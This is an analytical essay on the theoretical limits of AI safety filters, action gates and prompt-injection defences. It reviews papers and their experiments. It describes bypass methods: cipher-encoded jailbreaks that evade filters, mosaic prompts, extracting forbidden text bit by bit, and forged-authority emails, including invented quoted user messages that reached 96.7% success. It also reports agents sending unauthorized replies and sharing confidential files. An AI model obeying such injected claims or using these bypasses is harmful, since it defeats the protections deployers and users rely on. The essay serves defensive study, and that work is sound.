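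*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved that concentration of measure affects not only continuous data but also sequences of n independently drawn blocks. If a classifier has a noticeable error rate on such sequences, an attacker can turn almost any of them into an error by changing a number of blocks proportional to √n. For 10,000 blocks, √n is 100, or 1% of the sequence. The theorem does not cover ordinary language, because the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. Changing 1% of the words in a contract can also change what it means.

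*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a theorem that seems to suggest the opposite. If two sequences have the same length and last token and differ in a small enough share of their tokens, a transformer's next-token predictions for them are almost the same. The theorem resembles a step in the proof by Yu and colleagues.

The two results are compatible. A small shift in probability can still flip a nearly balanced decision. A decision can also become wrong by staying the same when it should change, because the stability that limits an attacker's influence also limits the influence of a decisive fact. For example, if one digit in a long file changes a refund from $500 to $900, the model may give almost the same answer for both amounts.

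Other theorists avoid the problem of separate tokens by treating the model's inputs as continuous vectors. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) sets one exact requirement for a region of harmful inputs and a different one for a region of benign inputs, and proves that no single model can meet both. The proof assumes that the functions involved are analytic, which means they are so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values throughout the connected space around it. But real prompts are separate points in that space, and an analytic function can take any chosen values at a finite number of points, so the proof does not rule out meeting both requirements on a finite set of prompts. It also does not show how closely a model could approximate both requirements across the full regions.

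Some results give the defender a guarantee. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) studies classifiers that hide each token at random, with probability m, and average the results. Suppose such a classifier, used as a filter, flags a harmful request with probability p. It will then flag any version that differs in d tokens with probability at least

p − (1 − mᵈ),

or zero if that number is negative. With m = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the guarantee is 85% for one changed token and about 30% for ten. From 29 changed tokens on, there is no guarantee. The paper proves that the bound is the best possible for classifiers about which nothing else is known. Hiding nine tokens in ten also makes a p as high as 0.95 hard to achieve.

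*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves a guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in the input. The guarantee covers harmful strings that stop working once at least k characters change. It does not cover persuasive requests in ordinary language, which may still work after many such changes.

All of these distances restrict the attacker to inputs that resemble a given starting text. A customer who types freely into a chat window is under no such restriction. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining robustness as

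1 − sup Risk(a, f),

where f is the model, a is an attack, and the supremum (the highest value, or the limit that the values approach) is taken over all the attacks that the evaluator admits. If the attacker may write anything, a single reliably failing input brings this measure close to zero, and the distance from ordinary messages no longer matters.

Finding that input may still be difficult. Shafahi and colleagues note that computational difficulty could prevent attacks in practice even where adversarial examples exist. None of the theorems above bounds how long a search would take against a current commercial model, so how quickly skilled attackers succeed has to be measured.

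Under this definition, restricting the inputs an agent can receive never raises the worst-case risk and can lower it without a better model. If the retailer's refund agent receives only an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a list, an attacker has far fewer inputs to try than in an open conversation. The retailer could also test every combination of reason and amount band, whereas it could not test every possible free-text message.

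## Which rules can any program check exactly?

A filter is a separate program that blocks outputs that break a rule. Some of its limits don't depend on attackers or training. In computability theory, the study of which problems computers can solve at all, a rule is decidable if some program can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether a case violates it. No such program exists for an undecidable rule, however much computing power is available.

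### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer it correctly for every program and input. If a program H could, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D would then do the opposite, running forever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, either answer from H about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

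Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program that only prints one line obviously stops. If a program stops, running it will eventually show this, but no amount of waiting can prove that a program never stops.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must approve programs before they run. For a ban such as "never open the safe", running the program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can confirm every safe program. A confidentiality rule is harder to check. If a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it received, no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every compliant program. The same is true of a rule that every request must eventually get an answer.

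A very short program can be hard to judge. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

### From stopping to breaking a rule

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide, from the text of an arbitrary program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. But a simple search can determine whether a program contains the word "refund", which is a property of its text rather than its behaviour.

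If the retailer's agent can write and run scripts, no filter can correctly determine, for every script, whether it will issue a refund above $500. A vendor that claims to offer such a filter must be wrong. For any program M, there is a script that first runs M without any visible effect and then, if M stops, issues a $900 refund. This script breaks the rule exactly if M stops, so a filter that judged all such scripts correctly would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

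Rice's original theorem concerned the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for actions, because a program can do harm without returning a result. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property. It is undecidable if someone must judge an arbitrary program in advance, but the retailer only needs to stop each excessive refund when the agent attempts it, which is much easier.

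In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models. They distinguish semantic censorship, which judges what a text means or does, from syntactic censorship, which judges its form. Since models can write programs, a semantic filter would have to judge programs by their behaviour, which is undecidable. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem remains hard in practice.

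The retailer's agent, as described so far, doesn't write programs. It picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the effect of a refund call is clear from the call itself. Rice's theorem becomes relevant if the agent runs code or writes code for someone else to run.

### When an exact filter exists

Amer and colleagues treat a rule about outputs as a set of forbidden strings, and assume that the model can produce every finite string, given some prompt and some random choices. They found that, under this assumption, any such rule has an exact filter if and only if the rule is decidable.

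One direction is immediate. If a program decides the rule, the filter can run that program on each output and block whatever is forbidden.

For the other direction, suppose an exact filter exists. The filter takes a prompt and an output, and is guaranteed to be right only about outputs the model can produce on that prompt. To determine whether a string w is forbidden, a program can run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices until one produces w. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. The program then gives the filter that prompt and w. The filter's verdict is correct because the model can produce w on that prompt, so the program decides the rule.

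By the same construction, every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many errors. If a filter misjudged only finitely many strings, a programmer could add a list of those exceptions, and the corrected program would decide the rule, which is impossible. If the filter is sound, all of its errors are outputs that the rule permits but the filter blocks.

The proof does not depend on how the filter works, so it also covers filters that are language models. Amer and colleagues prove that every randomised filter for an undecidable rule has at least a 50% chance of error on some output. They also prove that, when a rule forbids infinitely many strings, no program can determine from an arbitrary filter's code whether the filter is sound. A vendor may still be able to prove that a particular filter is sound.

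Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a harmless program that a given sound approval procedure will never approve. The program searches for evidence that the procedure approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the procedure approved the program, the program would eventually find the evidence and open the safe. A sound procedure never approves a program that does this, so the search goes on forever and the safe stays closed. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the code that verifies the evidence, so the harmless programs that a sound procedure fails to approve are not all enormous.

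Many rules are decidable. A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly by reading the output once, and it can also enforce some rules that depend on context, such as allowing a word only when a certain other word follows. But the rule "state no false sentence of arithmetic" is undecidable, which is a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It becomes decidable if the sentences involve addition but not multiplication.

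### Limits on length, time and average error

Real models stop at a maximum output length, so they have a finite set of possible outputs. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem then no longer applies. A table that lists the right verdict for each output would be an exact filter. But for an undecidable rule, no general method can produce the right filter for every length limit. The table would also be enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. A much smaller exact filter may exist for a particular rule and length.

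A time limit also makes questions about programs decidable. To find out whether a script issues a forbidden refund within its first million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. Pérez-Acle proves that on ordinary computers, a checker that is always right must take a number of steps roughly proportional to the limit on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act on it within the time limit, the verdict is wrong. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer.

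The finite memory of real computers helps little, for the same reason. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so after 2ᵐ steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. With only 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

These results describe worst cases. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that a short test run usually gave the right answer, and that the difficulty came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. A deployer whose agent writes routine scripts might rarely meet one that is hard to judge, but an attacker could write one deliberately.

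Amer and colleagues also show why their theorems put no lower bound on average error. For any rule and any fixed pattern of use, a finite set of outputs accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A filter that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand. Such a filter exists mathematically even for an undecidable rule, but building it requires knowing the correct verdict for every output in the set.

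### Banning an action

An action gate is a program outside the model that receives every proposed action before it runs and can stop it. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact action gate exists if and only if some program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. A ban on listed actions easily meets this condition, because the gate only has to compare the next action with the list.

The script runs M and then issues a $900 refund. No filter can determine from the script's text, for every possible M, whether the refund will happen. The gate can prevent the violation without predicting it. If M never stops, the script never requests a refund and the gate has nothing to block. If M stops, the gate receives a request for $900 with no approval and blocks it. A harmless script runs without interruption.

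For this result to hold, Amer and colleagues require that the forbidden actions form a definite list and that the gate receive every action and be able to stop it. If the agent can also pay customers by writing directly to the accounts database, a gate on only the refund tool will miss those payments.

A gate can also enforce many rules about sequences of actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves which of these rules a gate can enforce while leaving every compliant sequence unchanged. Each violation of such a rule must occur at a definite point in the sequence, and a program must be able to recognise that point from the actions so far and any trusted facts it receives.

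Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. One rule limits how much it may transfer to any one recipient in a day, and another forbids it from sending anything after the user revokes its access. A gate can enforce the first rule with a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock, and the second only by remembering the revocation. A third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. A gate can easily check the recipient, but deciding whether the text contains personal data requires judging its meaning, which Ray leaves to a fallible classifier.

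Gates that can only allow, block or replace an action cannot enforce rules about what must eventually happen. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot check whether the confirmation will come. The agent may never confirm a payment that the gate allows, but blocking the payment may disrupt a sequence that would have complied. A retailer could avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment, since the gate can check whether the confirmation has already happened.

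Gate rules can themselves become too complex to analyse. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules forbids anything. In a more restricted language, where counters only increase and rules compare them with fixed limits, a program can always determine this. That language can still express spending caps and revoked access.

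### Banning a meaning

The gate loses its advantage when the harm lies in the content of an action. Some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and do harm through what they write. Similarly, if a rule forbids an agent from sending certain kinds of messages, the gate can identify a "send" action but must also determine whether the message is forbidden. Amer and colleagues prove that if the rule about messages is undecidable, no action gate can enforce it exactly.

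A second gate further along can sometimes help. If the agent sends a script to another of the retailer's servers, no check at the moment of sending can always predict what the script will do, but a gate on that server can block a forbidden refund when the script requests it. The deployer cannot add a second gate when the agent's output goes to a computer outside the deployer's control or to a customer who reads it.

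Glukhov and colleagues identified another difficulty with content, which persists even when outputs have a maximum length. A user can ask a model to encode its answer, for example by shifting every letter three places in the alphabet. They argue that if the original answer is forbidden, the encoded version should be too, provided the recipient can decode it. But for any permitted string, there is some code in which it stands for a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the output, with no information about which codes the recipient can decode, would therefore have to block everything or nothing.

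This theorem defines forbidden output very broadly. Even "Thank you for your order" could count as forbidden, because two people might have agreed that it stands for a card number. The theorem also assumes that the model can encode its output in whatever way the user specifies. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover filters that see the whole conversation, which might detect the request to encode the answer. The theorem does not contradict the result that exact filters exist for outputs of bounded length, because Amer and colleagues define a rule as a fixed set of strings, regardless of what the recipient can decode.

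Even a filter that judged each output correctly could fail to prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe an attack they call a mosaic prompt, in which the user obtains permitted pieces and assembles them into something forbidden. In their example, a user makes three requests in separate conversations: a company email that asks the reader to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a remote server. Each has legitimate uses, but together they make a program for stealing passwords. The attack is limited because a user who obtained the letters of the alphabet one at a time, for instance, would learn nothing without already knowing how to put them together.

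A user can extract a forbidden text even if the model has only two permitted outputs. The user asks the model to convert the text to binary, then give one permitted reply for each 0 and the other for each 1. A 16-digit card number would take 54 replies.

As a safer alternative, Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]", with software filling in the blanks. The deployer can check a short list of templates in advance. Users who can still type freely might extract information bit by bit from the model's choice of template, so they also consider restricting inputs to templates. If both inputs and outputs are templates and there is no randomness, a lookup table could replace the model, so this approach gives up a lot of flexibility.

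### A broader claim based on Gödel's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes more broadly that every policy has adversarial prompts that evade it. The proof does not establish that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules, although NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced it in June 2026 as a mathematical proof of that claim.

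Vassilev adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Let x be a forbidden prompt, and consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". There are only finitely many algorithms of length n or less, and Vassilev assumes infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that x. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n the program is therefore shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can never verify any of these true statements.

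However, the checker cannot prove the length of the shortest program that outputs x, but a filter can block a forbidden prompt without knowing that length. The proof even relies on a program being able to list the forbidden prompts one by one.

A text search can exactly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the argument applies in full to this policy. The theorem therefore cannot imply that every policy has prompts that evade it.

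Vassilev also offers a version for models with finite context windows, which limit how much text a model can read at once. These models have a longest possible prompt, and a program can output any prompt by containing its text. The statement is therefore false for every prompt once n is somewhat greater than the length of the longest one. The paper treats the theorem as satisfied here because the checker can't prove the statement, but the theorem also requires the statement to be true. The original argument can still work for smaller n, but it again concerns the length of programs.

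Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating defences against them, and preparing for quick recovery. The record of successful attacks, which the paper also cites, is enough to support this advice without the theorem.

### The retailer's four rules

Rule (a), no refund above $500 without a manager's approval, is decidable once the retailer settles a few details. The gate needs the amount and an approval record that the agent cannot create or alter. A claim in the chat that a manager agreed is not enough. The rule should also limit the total refunded per order, because otherwise the agent could pay $900 as two refunds of $450. Ray proves that a gate can enforce this kind of limit on a running total.

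To enforce rule (b), send no customer record outside the company, the gate must check both the recipient and the content of each message. It can check the recipient exactly by comparing the address with a list of company addresses. Checking the content is harder because the agent could paraphrase or encode a customer record. The retailer can make the rule decidable by forbidding the agent to send anything to outside addresses. If the agent must write to customers, the retailer could allow only fixed templates, with the order system filling in the order number and delivery date. The agent could still convey a little information through which messages it sends and how many, but a cap on messages per recipient would limit this.

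Rule (c), give no advice that could injure someone, does not define a set of forbidden outputs, so the theorems do not apply to it as written. Amer and colleagues prove that no program can decide which messages would lead an idealised recipient to a harmful action, but this recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say the result is not a theorem about persuasion. If the advice includes code, though, Rice's theorem applies to what the code does. The retailer could substitute a decidable rule, such as requiring the agent to answer safety questions only with passages copied from the product manual. A program can check that a passage matches the manual, but not that the manual's advice is safe for a particular customer. Recognising which questions concern safety would also take judgement, unless the agent answered every question this way.

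Rule (d), do not flatter the customer, also lacks a definition. A list of banned phrases would be decidable, but the agent could flatter in other words. The retailer could instead define flattery as any reply that a chosen classifier scores above 0.8. That is also decidable, because the classifier always returns a score, so a filter could enforce it exactly. But the filter would also enforce the classifier's mistakes, and only testing can show how closely its scores match what the retailer means by flattery.

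## Can a filter or the model tell a forbidden request from a permitted one?

A decidable rule can still fail because the filter or model applying it cannot identify the requests that break it. A forbidden request may be hidden in a form that takes too much computing to uncover, though more computing power can help. Some defences have to treat similar prompts similarly, so they cannot draw a sharp line between safe and unsafe prompts. Whether a request is forbidden may also depend on a fact missing from the input to both the filter and the model, which more computing power cannot supply.

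### Requests too costly for a filter to read

A filter has to read every message, so deployers usually choose one that is much smaller and faster than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for certain models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish from ordinary ones.

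The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number n. The final remainder is the key to the message. Each squaring uses the previous result, so adding more computers does not speed up the process.

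The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because only the creator knows the two primes, p and q, whose product is n. Squaring r a total of t times gives r to the power 2ᵗ, and the creator can replace that huge exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77 and the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the solver needs billions of steps and the creator only a few thousand. Nobody has proved that the solver has no shortcut, but cryptographers have not found one in decades of trying.

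The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits, which a filter could block, so the attacker hides them in ordinary text. A program that writes realistic customer messages makes many random choices, such as between "hello" and "hi". Ball and colleagues replace those choices with the digits of the puzzle and the encrypted request. The result reads like any other message from the program, perhaps a question about a late parcel. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without time for the squarings cannot tell that the message contains anything unusual.

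### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires innocent prompts to vary a great deal, because the puzzle is hidden in that variation. A puzzle of secure size takes thousands of bits. If the retailer's refund form accepts only a ten-digit order number, an amount below $10,000 and one of ten reasons, there are 10¹⁷ ways to fill it in. A single form therefore holds less than 57 bits, which is too few for a secure puzzle.

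"Significantly faster" also has a technical meaning. If the puzzle takes t sequential steps, the guarantee covers filters limited to about tᵋ sequential steps, for some ε below 1. With ε = 0.5, a puzzle of a trillion steps defeats filters limited to a million. A filter only ten times smaller than the model may fall outside the guarantee. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat any polynomial-time filter, but these assume that someone has built the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key.

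The most important assumption is about the model. Ball and colleagues construct one that looks for hidden puzzles in every message, and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that a single counterexample is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter without access to a model's internals needs one that works for every model. That is a good argument about regulators, but a retailer only needs a filter that works for the model it has chosen. The theorem gives no reason to think that a commercial model decodes puzzles from a customer's choice of words. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived flaws have appeared in real systems before. In 2016, an attacker used one to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

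A cruder version of the attack works on commercial models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes how Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues replaced each letter of a forbidden request with another and told the model how to reverse the substitution. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not decode the requests and passed them to the models, which decoded and answered them. Unlike the prompts in the theorem, these visibly contain coded text and decoding instructions. A retailer whose customers never need to send coded text could block such messages without decoding them.

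*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the original paper, measured how encoding prompts affected two small filters. Llama Guard, with 8 billion parameters, let through 34.4% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts as written and 88.1% after a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places. ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, let through 79.5% and 91.9%. The large rise for Llama Guard supports the idea that attackers can exploit a filter's limited computing power. ShieldGemma missed most of the prompts even in plain English, so its main weakness was not an inability to decode them.

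### Filters that read the answer

A filter on the model's output has more information, and Ball and colleagues allow it more computing power than the model. They still prove that, for every model, there is a modified model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful outputs from safe ones. The measure of harm may take far longer to evaluate than the filter can run. It represents consequences that emerge only after someone acts on the output. Their example of a hard-to-spot harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

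This theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) repeats the point. Rule (a), the refund limit, is such an easy case because the proposed refund includes its amount. Rule (c), on dangerous advice, is closer to the hard cases that the theorem addresses. But the proof uses a measure of harm designed to be hard to evaluate, so the theorem does not show how hard it is to predict real injuries.

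A filter could also rewrite each prompt to try to destroy any message hidden in the wording. Ball and colleagues show that this fails if the message can survive the filter's edits. To make it survive, they use methods from watermarking, which marks a model's text so that the model's owner can recognise it later. No known watermark survives every edit that preserves the meaning, so this result may not apply to a filter that paraphrases thoroughly.

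### Intelligence and judgment

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, meaning that nobody can make a powerful, untrusted model safe by placing filters around it. The 2026 version adds that resources for safety must at least match those for capability, and that safety work needs access to the model's internals. Greg Gluch told Quanta Magazine that they began by asking whether one can align models externally, without understanding how they work inside. The magazine reports that the answer is a resounding no and that a way through will always exist.

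The theorems prove only that no low-compute filter can be guaranteed to work for every model and every kind of harm. They do not prove that every filtered system can be bypassed, or that a filter as large as the model would be enough. Some rules also don't need a filter that grows with the model. For example, a program that checks a refund against a $500 limit remains correct however capable the agent becomes.

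### Defences that cannot jump

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They give each prompt x a score f(x) for how badly the model behaves in response, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. They then consider three properties that a deployer might want from a defence D:

- D is continuous, so small changes to a prompt produce only small changes in the rewritten prompt.
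- D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- D makes every prompt safe.

No defence has all three properties if some prompts are safe, others are unsafe, and together they form a connected space, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces.

In a simple case of the proof, prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and a prompt is safe if its score is below 0.5. A defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must send 0.4 to 0.4, 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.499 to 0.499. These prompts and their rewritten versions both approach 0.5, so a continuous defence must also send 0.5 to 0.5. But a score of 0.5 is not safe, so the defence has failed to make every prompt safe. The general proof applies the same argument at the edge of the safe region.

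A defence that isn't continuous can solve the problem by leaving every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and sending the rest to 0. Sending every prompt to 0 also works, but it loses the content of the safe prompts.

In this example, the theorem guarantees only a very small failure. Suppose the defence leaves x unchanged below 0.5 and maps it to 1 − x otherwise. This defence is continuous, and the only prompt it fails to make safe is 0.5, exactly on the threshold. If the retailer sets the threshold slightly below the point where real harm begins, that failure is harmless. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing such a threshold.

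Their strongest result says that a whole region of prompts stays clearly unsafe, but it needs another condition. Let z be a prompt on the threshold that the defence leaves unchanged, and consider a prompt at a small distance δ from z. If the defence stretches distances by a factor of at most K, it can move this prompt by at most (K + 1)δ. Let ℓ be the greatest change in score per unit of distance along the moves the defence makes. The defence then lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)δ. Suppose the score rises at a rate G as one moves from z into the unsafe region. The prompt stays unsafe if

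G > ℓ(K + 1).

In the number example, G is 1, and ℓ is 1 for any defence that moves anything, so the condition becomes 1 > K + 1, which is never true. More generally, the condition fails whenever the defence moves some prompt in a direction where the score changes as fast as it does anywhere. It holds for defences that push prompts mostly in directions that barely affect safety, and those would be expected to leave some prompts unsafe.

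Bhatt and colleagues tested the result on a map of how GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, responded to prompts that differed in how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. Of 82 points on the map, 66 were unsafe. They designed a smooth defence that moved points almost at right angles to the direction in which the score fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three particular points would stay unsafe, and they did. Another defence could make points jump up to eight squares across the map, and it left no point above the threshold, which illustrates how much the result depends on continuity. Neither defence rewrote an actual prompt, so the test provides little evidence of how well real defences work.

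### Why most deployed defences escape the trilemma

Most rules require a jump, as rule (a) does at $500. Blocklists and classifiers that refuse a prompt outright both make such a jump. Bhatt and colleagues exclude both from their theorem, along with training, output filters, human review and systems that combine several components.

Text also changes in jumps, one token at a time. Bhatt and colleagues respond that a continuous score can always be fitted to a finite set of observations. That is true, but a defence only receives actual text, so it doesn't have to behave continuously between one prompt and the next.

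They also prove a result for finite sets of prompts, without assuming continuity. A defence that leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt safe must send at least two different prompts to the same result. This is hardly a defect, because a defence may discard differences on purpose, as the retailer does if it turns every unapproved request above $500 into the same message to a manager. Bhatt and colleagues agree that such a defence works this way, and point out that attack detection must use the original prompts.

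The paper's proofs were verified with Lean, a program that checks every step, so the mathematics is sound. The subtitle suggests that the paper explains why prompt injection defence wrappers fail in general, but the theorem explains only the failures of smooth rewriters.

### True and forged claims of authority

Suppose the retailer's agent receives an email asking for a $640 refund, with a forwarded note in which a manager appears to approve it. The text would be the same whether the note was genuine or the sender had invented it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this kind of ambiguity limits what agents can do safely.

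They build on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, which involve the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. A retailer may give a customer's address to a courier to deliver a parcel, but giving the same address to an advertiser would violate the norm.

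Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. They argue that a prompt injection usually supplies a false value for one of the theory's five parameters, such as a forged sender or an invented approval. The action would be appropriate if the claim were true, so an agent that rejects all such claims will reject some true ones.

The theorem quantifies the trade-off. Suppose the agent has the same information, including its memory and the results of any checks, whether the manager approved the refund or an attacker forged the note. It must then pay with the same probability p in both cases. It wrongly pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine customer with probability 1 − p. These error rates always sum to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

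Greater intelligence does not change this sum, but the theorem applies only if two such situations exist. If the agent can look up approvals in a record that outsiders cannot alter, it sees different information in the genuine and forged cases, so the theorem does not apply to them. For a rule as narrow as (a), one reliable record covers every case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that attackers can always invent claims that the available checks do not cover, which may be true of an assistant that handles all of someone's email.

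### The paired emails

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause. In one email, the clause said that someone had authorised the recipient's email assistant to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email used typical attack phrases such as "ignore all instructions".

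They first tested whether two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could pick out the emails that claimed authority. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen email that claims authority a higher score than a randomly chosen email that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

This shows that detectors trained on typical attack phrases miss a politely worded claim of authority. The task may still be possible, because the clauses differ and a detector trained on such pairs might learn to separate them. But no detector could learn from the email alone whether the claim is true.

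They then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection. Both models could send replies. In half the tests, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the model should not have sent anything. In the other half, the user asked it to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
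|---|---|---:|---:|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, the safety-trained model, sent far more unauthorised replies than its baseline, Llama. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have taught it to resist the typical wording of attacks, but not to judge what the user had permitted. SecAlign did resist typical attacks, sending nothing in response to 4,300 injections written by people. Llama also sent nothing, and it flagged 89.8% of the injections as suspicious when asked, compared with 54.6% for SecAlign.

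The claim of authority itself added only three or four percentage points. In most of their failures, both models replied when the user had asked for a summary, though they had all the information they needed to avoid that.

Forged evidence worked much better when the attacker could adapt it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that Anthropic has since replaced, sent an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of 150 scenarios with the original emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model repeatedly rewrite each email in response to the agent's behaviour, and the attack succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. Claude had treated the original claim as coming from the sender, but it treated the invented quotation as an instruction from the user.

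Training a model to treat every quoted message as unreliable would stop this trick, but the model would then also ignore the real approvals people forward to each other every day.

### Facts that never enter the conversation

An agent can lack the fact that decides whether a request is permitted, even when everyone is honest. In an example from Wu and Gong's *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a file called "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. The third file is a confidential staffing plan that HR had put there temporarily, and nothing in its name or the folder listing shows that it is confidential.

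Wu and Gong use the term "policy-invisible violation" for an action that the user asked for and that fits the conversation, but that breaks a rule because of a fact the agent was never shown. The fact may concern a person, such as an outside lawyer whose contract has ended, or something that happened earlier. For example, an agent may be allowed to read both a partner's brochure and a confidential quarterly report, but then break a rule by emailing the partner a summary of the two.

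Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky tasks of this kind and 60 similar but harmless ones, and gave them to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of the risky tasks (90% to 98%). The system prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong say probably raised the rate. The small differences between models are more informative than the rate. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rule in 56 tasks, and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 nano in 59.

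Adding the company's general rules to the system prompt, but not the facts about particular files and people, reduced the violation rate from 95.3% to 40.7%. The effect varied widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate falling to 25% and GPT-5.4 nano's remaining at 85%. The rules did not identify which files were confidential, but they could make a model more cautious when a request's wording suggested a problem. Wu and Gong also counted violations in the harmless tasks, and that number barely changed. The count excludes needless refusals, so it does not show whether the extra caution led models to refuse more harmless tasks.

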